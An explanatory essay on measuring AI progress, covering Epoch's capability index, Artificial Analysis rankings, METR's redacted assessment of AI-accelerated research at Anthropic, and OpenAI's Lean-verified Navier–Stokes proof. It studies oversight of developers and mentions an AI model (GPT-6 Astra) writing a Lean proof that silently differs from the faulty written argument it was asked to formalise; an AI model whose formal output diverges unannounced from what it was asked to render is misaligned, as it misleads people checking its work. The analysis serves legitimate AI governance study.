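Epoch borrowed the idea from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took exams of different difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α. Together these predict the model's score:

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

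This is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses for time horizons. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A benchmark with a steep slope separates models close to its difficulty well, but much weaker models all score near 0% and much stronger ones near 100%.

Suppose model A has taken only WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and scored 60%. Model B has taken only ARC-AGI, an older puzzle test from the makers of ARC-AGI-3, and scored 65%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives both tests a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. Rearranging the formula gives each model's capability:

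C = D + ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

C_A = 145.4 + ln(0.60 / 0.40) / 0.08 = 150.5

C_B = 145.4 + ln(0.65 / 0.35) / 0.21 = 148.3

Model A comes out about two points ahead despite its lower percentage. Putting 150.5 back into the first formula predicts that A would score 74% on ARC-AGI, which it never took.

Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance, so Epoch estimates them from the scores at the same time as the models' capabilities. This is possible because many models have taken several of the same tests, which shows how hard one test is compared with another. The overlap is fairly small. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. To limit the effect of these gaps, Epoch now includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

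Epoch doesn't use release dates or training compute to calculate the index, so its steady rise over time is a result and not something built into the method. But the units are a convention. Epoch sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 125.8 in Epoch's data to December 2025. In September 2026 Epoch put GPT-6 Astra at 167. The gain of about 41 points in three and a half years is twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

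Most of the gain came after September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. The data behind that estimate stop just before Astra. Between GPT-5 and Astra, the highest score rose 17 points in almost 13 months, or about 16 points a year.

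Ho and colleagues made a forecast that can now be checked. On their paper's scale, the leading models were improving by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about 13 points a year on the present scale (11 to 16). The rate from GPT-5 to Astra is at the top of that range, but it probably overstates the underlying trend a little because the period measured ends on the day of a record.

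It is less certain that progress sped up in 2024. Ho and colleagues found that the rate nearly doubled around April of that year, from 0.35 to 0.69 units. But when they ran their method on artificial data that contained no acceleration, they still detected one 38% of the time on average. METR's time horizons also began growing faster in 2024, which gives the finding some support. The two records aren't fully independent, though, since METR tests mainly programming and related technical work, and Ho and colleagues think their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Reasoning models are particularly good at such tasks, so an index with more tests of writing or office work might show a smaller change.

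Epoch re-estimates every model's score whenever it adds results, so old scores change even when nobody has retested the model. The table shows three sets of estimates for the same models. The first column comes from the 2025 paper, converted by matching the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on the two scales.

| Model | 2025 paper, converted | Data to December 2025 | September 2026 | 90% interval, September 2026 |
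|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.0 | 125.8 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| o1 | 141.2 | 142.3 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 150 | 150 | none, because Epoch fixes its value |

These shifts are too small to matter for the long trend, but some models' scores have moved more. An older Epoch AI page listed GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap model, at 138.8 with high reasoning effort, while the September table lists it at 141.1. At the current pace, the leading developers take two months to gain that much. Anyone comparing two models should therefore take both values from the same edition.

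The index can't separate the very best models either. Just before Astra's release, Claude Fable 5 was at 162.5, GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, Claude Opus 5 at 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.1. Each had a 90% interval about six points wide. These intervals describe each model's distance from the two models whose scores are fixed, so the gap between two new models may be somewhat less uncertain than the intervals imply. Still, the 1.4 points between the highest and lowest of these four scores equal only about five weeks of progress at 14 points a year.

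### What a single number hides

Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test. It acknowledges that an absolute value, such as 167, is meaningless on its own, but argues that a rise from 140 to 150 should in theory be as impressive as one from 100 to 110. That equality depends on the logistic curve. Another curve might fit the scores about as well and space the models differently, while leaving their order almost unchanged. The index is therefore better evidence for ranking Astra above GPT-4 than for the size of the gap between them.

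When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, a gain of 14 points a year means that horizons double about every four months. Because the two measures use different units, the same progress looks like a straight line on Epoch's chart and an exponential curve on METR's, so neither shape proves that AI is improving steadily or explosively.

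Scores near the ceiling cause another problem. On a test with ARC-AGI's slope, going from 50% to 51% implies a gain of 0.2 points in capability, but going from 98% to 99% implies 3.3 points, so one lucky answer or faulty question can change the estimate a lot. Epoch reduces this problem by combining many tests, but it needs a constant supply of harder ones. Ho and colleagues warn that the estimated difficulty of new benchmarks is probably too high, because few models do well on them at first.

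The index also inherits the faults of the tests it uses, such as the broken programming tasks in SWE-bench. Epoch runs some benchmarks itself with a consistent set-up but takes other scores from outside leaderboards and developers' own reports, where the harness may differ from model to model. Developers can choose which results to report. Epoch's own tests and the independent leaderboards partly offset this, because they include unflattering scores too.

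Combining tests averages out unrelated errors, but not errors that affect many tests in the same direction. If developers train heavily for the best-known benchmarks, many of their scores will rise together, and so will the index. Epoch has seen some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make those models look closer to the leaders than they are. The weighting is also somewhat arbitrary. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence.

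A single number also hides differences in what models are good at. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. Adding programming tests to the index would therefore tend to help Anthropic, and adding image tests would tend to help Google.

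For anyone interested in the limits of AI, the index's most serious gap is the models it leaves out. Epoch can include only models with enough published scores, which in practice are mostly those that outsiders can use. The September table lists neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Mythos 5, although Anthropic had announced both by June. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, but according to the profile *Epoch AI*, its values aren't comparable with the public ones.

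### Who pays Epoch

Epoch has taken money from two of the companies it tracks. Google DeepMind funded the "Rosetta Stone" paper, and two of its five authors work there. Epoch describes the index as an independent product to which it holds full rights.

OpenAI's funding of Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark caused more trouble. OpenAI commissioned the original 300 problems and could see most of them and their solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced o3's score on the benchmark, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about it. In January 2025 Epoch acknowledged that it should have been more open and explained what OpenAI could see. It also prepared 50 problems whose solutions it would keep from OpenAI, so that it could check whether OpenAI's models do suspiciously well on the others.

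Epoch's results since then don't suggest that it favours its funders. Its FrontierMath score for o3 was far below the one OpenAI had announced. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that in Epoch's tests, Anthropic's model scored 88% on the hardest tier and OpenAI's scored about 75%. In the September 2026 table, the last Google model to set an ECI record was Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025.

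OpenAI's access is still a reason to treat its FrontierMath scores more cautiously than its rivals'. It matters less for the index, because FrontierMath is a small part of the data. A sceptic can also test for bias by using the public code to recalculate the index without FrontierMath and see whether the ranking changes.

### Artificial Analysis and the question of who leads

Artificial Analysis publishes the other widely used index. It runs a set of tests itself and takes a weighted average of the scores, without estimating how difficult each test is. The average is easy to understand, but scores from before and after a change of tests aren't comparable, because nothing ties the old scale to the new one.

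Astra scored 61 on one version of this index and 53 on a later one. By late November, after another overhaul, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gave it 57. Claude Opus 5's score fell further, from 63 in August to 51 on 7 September. Neither fall means that a model got worse. If both earlier scores came from the same version, the changes also turned Opus 5's two-point lead into a two-point lead for Astra.

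Artificial Analysis has good reasons for changing its tests. On 4 September Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, which had become too easy. Three days later, in version 4.3, it adopted a harder edition of Terminal-Bench and replaced a banking test with one covering a wider range of business tasks. Tests with private questions or answers rose from 40% to 45% of the total weight, which makes the index harder to game. More reliable grading can also change scores, and in August Artificial Analysis reported a slight rise from this alone.

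The table shows the leading model on each index at different times in 2026.

| Date | Index | Leading model |
|---|---|---|
| 16 June | Artificial Analysis 4.1 | Claude Fable 5 (60) |
| 6 August | Artificial Analysis 4.1.1 | Claude Opus 5 (63) |
| About 1 September | Epoch | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) |
| 7 September | Artificial Analysis 4.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra (53 each) |
| September, after Astra's release | Epoch | GPT-6 Astra (167) |

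The tie on 7 September depended on how the index weighted its tests. Terminal-Bench counted for 10% of the index, and Astra scored 59.1% on it against 52.0% for Fable 5.1, which gave Astra a lead of 0.7 index points. Fable 5.1 made up the difference on other tests, including one of programming for scientific research. A little more weight on Terminal-Bench would have put OpenAI ahead, while more weight on the science programming test would have put Anthropic ahead. Artificial Analysis also found that Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on GDPval-AA, which covers tasks from 44 occupations.

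Which model is best can also depend on cost and availability. Astra reached its score of 53 at an average of $3.26 per task, while Fable 5.1 cost $7.63. On the November version, Astra scored 57 with the most reasoning effort and only 43 with the least, so a customer who chooses the faster, cheaper setting gets much weaker performance than the headline score. In June, Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5 four points ahead of everything else, but nobody could use it at the time, and the best available model was Claude Opus 4.8.

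There is therefore no single answer to whether Anthropic or OpenAI was ahead between June and September 2026, though both indexes had the two companies at or near the top throughout. Google was further back. On Epoch's scale, its best model released by the end of July scored 154.6, almost eight points behind Fable 5, or nearly seven months at the current rate of progress. These rankings date quickly. By late November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, Google had released Gemini 4 Neon, and Anthropic had described a newer model in *Claude Fable 5.2*.

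### Is public testing enough?

All this testing arguably already gives the public most of what it needs. Epoch, Artificial Analysis, ARC Prize, METR and others use different tasks and harnesses, and some keep their questions private, so a developer can't easily prepare a model for all of them. The testers also work fast. Artificial Analysis published results for Astra the day after its release, and Vals AI, another company that tests models, evaluated Fable 5.1 on the day it came out (*Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026). A company that exaggerates its model's abilities risks being caught within days, as Meta was with Llama 4 Maverick.

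Frequent releases limit how far the public record can fall behind developers' best models. OpenAI set new records on Epoch's index in December 2025 and in February, March and April 2026. If a developer holds a model back for three months and improves at the public rate of 14 points a year, the public record understates its best model's score by only 3.5 points. Paying customers provide a further check, because they try models on work that no benchmark covers. Astra costs $50 per million output tokens, five times the median for comparable models, so its buyers have a strong reason to find out whether a cheaper model would do the job as well.

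For models on general sale, I find much of this persuasive in the case of ordinary work such as programming and mathematics.

The test results support this. At Astra's launch, OpenAI reported a lead of 2.1 percentage points over Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Artificial Analysis ran the same benchmark and found a lead of 7.1 points, so OpenAI had not exaggerated its advantage. Agreement between testers with different methods is also good evidence of large differences, such as the one between GPT-4 and any leading model of 2026. Customers' experience is harder to use as evidence because most of it stays private and companies also choose models for their price, speed or fit with existing software.

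Public testing is much less informative about dangerous abilities, even in released models. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that block some requests about biology and cybersecurity. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that testers who met a refusal could either count it as a failure or pass the question to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In Artificial Analysis's testing, Opus 4.8 took over on roughly 8% of tasks. The resulting score describes what a customer gets, but it mixes two models and may understate what Fable 5 can do without its safeguards. Vals AI still met frequent refusals on biology and cybersecurity tasks with Fable 5.1.

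The argument from frequent releases also requires that developers eventually release their best models and that progress inside a company is no faster than progress in public. Anthropic did not put Claude Mythos 5 on general sale, and outsiders could not evaluate it independently, so having more testers would not have helped.

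## Looking inside a developer: METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders can study a developer's unreleased models only if the developer gives them access. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, what METR called an unprecedented degree of access to internal data. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and whether AI was the reason. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, dangerous abilities could appear with little warning.

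METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) estimates that the pace has about doubled. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can check only part of the argument.

### What METR could see

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. It used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens for using Anthropic's models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

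The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing used in training, headcount, lines of code, spending on AI agents, staff surveys, and past figures on algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability Anthropic gets from a given amount of computing. METR also held about 15 interviews.

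METR did not test the unreleased models, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that it neither requested nor received access to them. METR chose its own methods, but the scores it analysed came from Anthropic. If Anthropic had tested its newer models with a better harness than it used for the older ones, METR would have had to notice this in the records.

Anthropic refused a few requests for information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews left out some topics for the same reason. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. The omission is significant because outsiders have few other ways to find out what share of its resources a developer devotes to safety.

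METR also disclosed a conflict of interest. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

### About twice as fast

METR's main conclusion is about "well-specified tasks", which have clear goals and gradable results. Most of the METR staff on the project think that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on such tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. METR writes that a large acceleration would be surprising in principle, because research tends to bring diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on adding computing power.

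The main evidence that readers can see is Anthropic's scores on AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that these scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

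That interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa says it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. This kind of index is better at ranking models than at measuring the distances between them, and estimating acceleration requires comparing those distances.

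The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 overstates its later progress. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores distort the comparison and 1.4 is a poor guide to Anthropic. Anthropic may also have been catching up, since a company that starts behind can improve faster than the field.

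METR gives two more reasons why it might be overestimating the acceleration. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later progress look fast by comparison, and AECI focuses on tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR might also be underestimating the acceleration, because some growth rates had risen again recently and AECI has sometimes understated how much more useful models became in practice.

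The published evidence makes some acceleration likely. The claim that the pace has doubled depends much more on METR's judgment and on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

### What the unreleased models change

The public record shows little sign of a doubling. The highest score on Epoch AI's public index rose only slightly faster between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra than it had on average since September 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier speed-up to April 2024, close to the start of METR's comparison period, so that speed-up cannot explain METR's finding.

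Anthropic's released and announced models gave mixed evidence on whether progress had sped up. Anthropic had fitted a straight line to the AECI scores of its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and the line rose by 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. But Claude Opus 4.7, a later and weaker model, was only about one point above it. A sceptic could reasonably argue that Mythos was a single jump and the underlying pace had not changed.

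More data can help distinguish a single jump from a lasting change. Suppose a company's models improve by 10 points a year, plus one jump of 5 points. In the six months that include the jump, they gain 10 points, which looks like a doubling of the rate to 20 a year. Over a full year they gain 15 points, or 1.5 times the usual rate, and over two years they gain 25, or 1.25 times the usual rate. If the jump was a one-off, the apparent acceleration should fade as newer models arrive.

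The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three newer, unreleased models available to METR, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October, respectively. To place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones, METR dated them by when most Anthropic employees could start using them.

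The apparent acceleration did not fade when these models were added to the data. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had estimated the acceleration at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that its own estimate of 1.9 is higher because it includes the newer models. Given the confidence interval, the difference is far too small to show that progress sped up again between the two estimates. But as METR concluded, it does make a lasting change more plausible than a single jump.

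If Anthropic's pace has doubled, public tests also fall further behind its best models. A model that Anthropic holds back for three months would be about 7 points ahead of the public record, instead of the 3.5 points implied by the public rate of 14 points a year.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that the computing power Anthropic uses for training did not grow fast enough to explain the acceleration. It attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this estimate subjective and very uncertain. If the estimate is right and the pace of improvement has doubled, then without AI the company would be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before.

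Causes other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, according to Brinsa. Another said that programming a single idea used to take a day or two, so staff never ran some experiments, but that with AI they now try far more ideas. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

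Staff surveys give a much larger number. In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, employees voted with emoji on how much Anthropic's most capable internal model increased their productivity. Their average answer was about 12 times, double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and faster individuals don't necessarily make a faster company. For example, an experiment that takes an hour to program may still wait days for computing power.

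People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 experiment described in IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on real tasks done by 16 experienced programmers. The programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when they could use it. The tools were much weaker than those of late 2026, so the slowdown is weak evidence about Anthropic today. But the programmers' misjudgment is still a good reason to distrust a self-reported factor of 12. METR (2026) likewise warned in its own May 2026 usage survey that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

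Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, thinks that a factor of around 10 is plausible. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

1. Progress comes from better methods and from more training compute. If only the methods improve faster, they must improve by more than a factor of two for overall progress to double. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up itself.
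2. Better methods require both researchers' work and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that progress on methods is proportional to the square root of the work done when experiment computing stays fixed.
3. To make methods improve 2 to 3 times as fast, researchers must therefore work 4 to 9 times as fast.
4. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which pushes the requirement up to perhaps 10.

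The result is close to the 12 in the Slack polls, but the agreement is weak support for either number. It depends on the square root, which is an assumption. In a more general version,

required speed-up of work = g^(1/λ)

where g is how many times faster methods improve and λ is the weight of researchers' work. Cotra's λ is 0.5. With λ at 0.7, the required speed-up is only about 3 to 5, and with λ at 0.3 it is about 10 to 39, even before allowing for harder ideas. A model with that much freedom could match a wide range of poll results. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain.

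She also argues that the process may compound, as faster researchers build better AI, which speeds them up again. She writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months, which removes one objection. But METR says it is not confident in that finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Its staff also heard that AI mainly assists researchers and cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. The forecast of superintelligence within a year therefore depends on assumptions that go well beyond METR's findings.

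### Two versions of the August risk report

METR also read the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic had written in August. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added there that a factor above two seemed plausible.

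METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version pointed to an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought it would have been more informative to describe this as roughly two than as less than two. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

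Although 1.97 is less than 2, no method in the assessment can tell the two apart, and the public wording hid how close to 2 Anthropic thought it was. This matters because a factor of two is also a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety commitments. As Cotra summarises the policy, Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

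METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, and considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Shortly before METR published the review, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its planned stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra believes Anthropic has already met that threshold.

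Cotra may be right, but the published numbers aren't enough to tell. The policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, whereas METR compared it with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR suspects that Anthropic's early growth was unusually slow. If the company had a faster sustained period that counts under the policy, the ratio would be lower. Anthropic's private estimate, its public wording and METR's headline figure all lie within the range of plausible error, so whether the ratio has reached the threshold of two is largely a matter of judgment.

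METR had already criticised the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. In its original review, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but based its view on other evidence, including its own tests.

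### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether a finding depended on it, and published a table of what it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

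METR wrote that readers therefore have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal." It reports that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. A reader who had that evidence might reasonably reach a different conclusion.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

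His argument is strong for details of methods that competitors could copy, but weaker for summary figures. A rival that learned how fast Anthropic's algorithmic efficiency has grown would learn something about what is possible, but not how to achieve it. The same figure would let readers test METR's claim that AI causes most of the acceleration. Nobody outside METR and Anthropic can tell how much of the redacted material was methods and how much was summary figures.

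Cotra (2026) had criticised reliance on private judgment six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that the science of losing control of AI is too immature for a simple verdict from an auditor. An accountant can sign off a company's books without publishing every invoice because accountants agree on how to check them. Evaluators have no such agreed methods for AI risk, so an expert's conclusion is hard to assess without the evidence behind it.

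Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting a report at all. He endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would give the evidence to people who don't compete with the company, though not necessarily to the public. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against its scaling policy. That can add evidence but is no substitute for having an outsider read the material Anthropic removed.

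### Who could change or block the findings

Anthropic agreed to different terms for different pieces of METR's work in the autumn of 2026, so "independent evaluation" by METR did not always mean the same thing.

| METR's work | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section of the August risk report, 20 October | The internal risk report only | Could veto publication or redact any part, but redacted nothing |
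| Assessment of research acceleration, 5 November | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact any non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |
| Employee-level access, announced 15 October | Internal tools and systems, with hardware and office space for six METR staff | No prior approval, with limited redactions |

The first row comes from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic had the strongest powers over that review but asked only for small changes, such as clearer wording. It had narrower powers over the acceleration assessment and used them heavily. A review's terms alone are therefore a poor guide to how much a reader will learn. How a company uses its powers also depends on how sensitive the findings are.

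CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes the separate programme that provides the employee-level access. Under it, Anthropic may still redact customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. This looks much narrower than the right to remove anything non-public. However, an evaluator that wants future access has a reason to be tactful under any contract, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR itself admitted that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

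METR also examined four developers together in its Frontier Risk Report, which METR's *Featured Research* dates to 19 May 2026 and lists as a partnership. METR accepted no payment for that work either. The November assessment covers only Anthropic, so it cannot show whether OpenAI or Google has sped up by a similar amount.

### Developers' own figures on automation

For other companies, outsiders mostly depend on what developers choose to report about their use of AI. Anthropic itself reported in June that Claude had produced over 80% of the code the company accepted into its software in May. In September it said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI instead reports how often its agents succeed at research tasks, with a rate of 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours.

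Nobody can rank the two companies with these numbers, because they are shares of different things. Anthropic's 80% is a share of code, its 26% is a share of work, and OpenAI's 46% is a share of attempted tasks. "Led" also depends on a judgment about who was in charge. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings, and the work still had human supervision. OpenAI might draw the line between leading and assisting differently if it used the same word.

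Even within one company, the share of code written by AI is hard to interpret, because the same percentage can reflect different changes in output. If Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code and the engineers still write as much themselves as they did before AI, the company produces five times as much code as before. But Claude could also write 80% of a total that hasn't grown, in which case the engineers write only a fifth as much as they used to and the company may not be producing anything faster.

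Thomas Kwa of METR estimated how much faster Anthropic's researchers were working from the eightfold rise in merged code per day that the company had reported for the second quarter of 2026. He notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions. A reader of his post pointed out that if coding used to take half of people's time and the other half is a strict bottleneck, even instant coding could only double what they finish. An eightfold rise in code would then mean at least four times as much code for each unit of other work, and the extra code might not be as useful. Another reader wrote that AI lets people test more product ideas for less money, but that they find good ones about as often as before.

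Revenue is easier to define, and it also seems to be accelerating. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in 2026. But he explains that much of this acceleration comes from Anthropic becoming a larger part of the total, because its revenue has been growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI's has been growing three- or fourfold.

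If one company starts with $10 billion in annual revenue and triples it every year, and another starts with $1 billion and grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 3.6-fold in the first year, 4.8-fold in the second and 6.7-fold in the third. Combined revenue growth can therefore accelerate without any change in how fast either company grows or how fast its models improve.

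## Results from unreleased models: OpenAI's mathematics papers

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model, which it described as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Four weeks later OpenAI published 722 manuscripts of further results. Outsiders could not use the model, but mathematicians can check a proof without it, so OpenAI's claims about its theorems are much easier to check than its claims about the model.

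### The Navier–Stokes proof

Engineers and weather forecasters use the Navier–Stokes equations to describe how fluids move. Nobody knew whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a smooth outside force acting on a fluid that starts at rest. The fluid forms a vortex that narrows and speeds up without limit, although its total energy stays finite. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

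The official problem consists of four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one counts as a solution. Under A and B, a fluid with no outside force always keeps moving smoothly. Under C and D, the motion can break down, and an outside force is allowed. OpenAI's proof establishes C and D, so it does not settle whether the motion can break down without an outside force.

### What Lean checks

OpenAI published the proof both as a paper and as code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. An author writes the definitions and the theorem in Lean, then supplies the proof as a series of logical steps. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the stated axioms and from what it has already checked. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof. The kernel applies the same checks whether a person or an AI model wrote the code.

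Readers still have to check that the proof doesn't add axioms or use "sorry", Lean's keyword for a gap in a proof, but software can search for both. A proof that passes is about as certain as mathematics gets. Scientific American wrote that Lean certification "all but guarantees" that the Navier–Stokes result is correct.

Lean can't check whether the formal theorem means what people think it means. For the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, so someone can prove in Lean that a − b is never negative, which is false for ordinary subtraction. The definitions behind the Navier–Stokes theorem are far more complicated, and someone who understands both Lean and fluid equations has to compare them with the official problem. The Lean project's public leaderboard has a similar division of work, in which new problems go through review before they join the benchmark and software verifies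 the solutions.

The written paper also needs its own check. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with the polynomial

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)²(x + 1)

which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of this fact, based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)². That is wrong, because at x = 0 it gives −1 and the polynomial equals 1. They asked for the same argument in Lean, and Astra instead wrote a valid proof with the correct factors. Lean accepted it, but the written proof was still wrong.

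Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. In one estimate, the paper bounds the derivatives of one function using four additional derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem requires five, so it is weaker, and it uses a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen believes the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem is therefore very probably true, but mathematicians who want to know why can't yet rely on the paper.

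Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. Their proof covers every possible text, including very ambiguous ones, so experts can still compare one carefully written theorem with its formal version.

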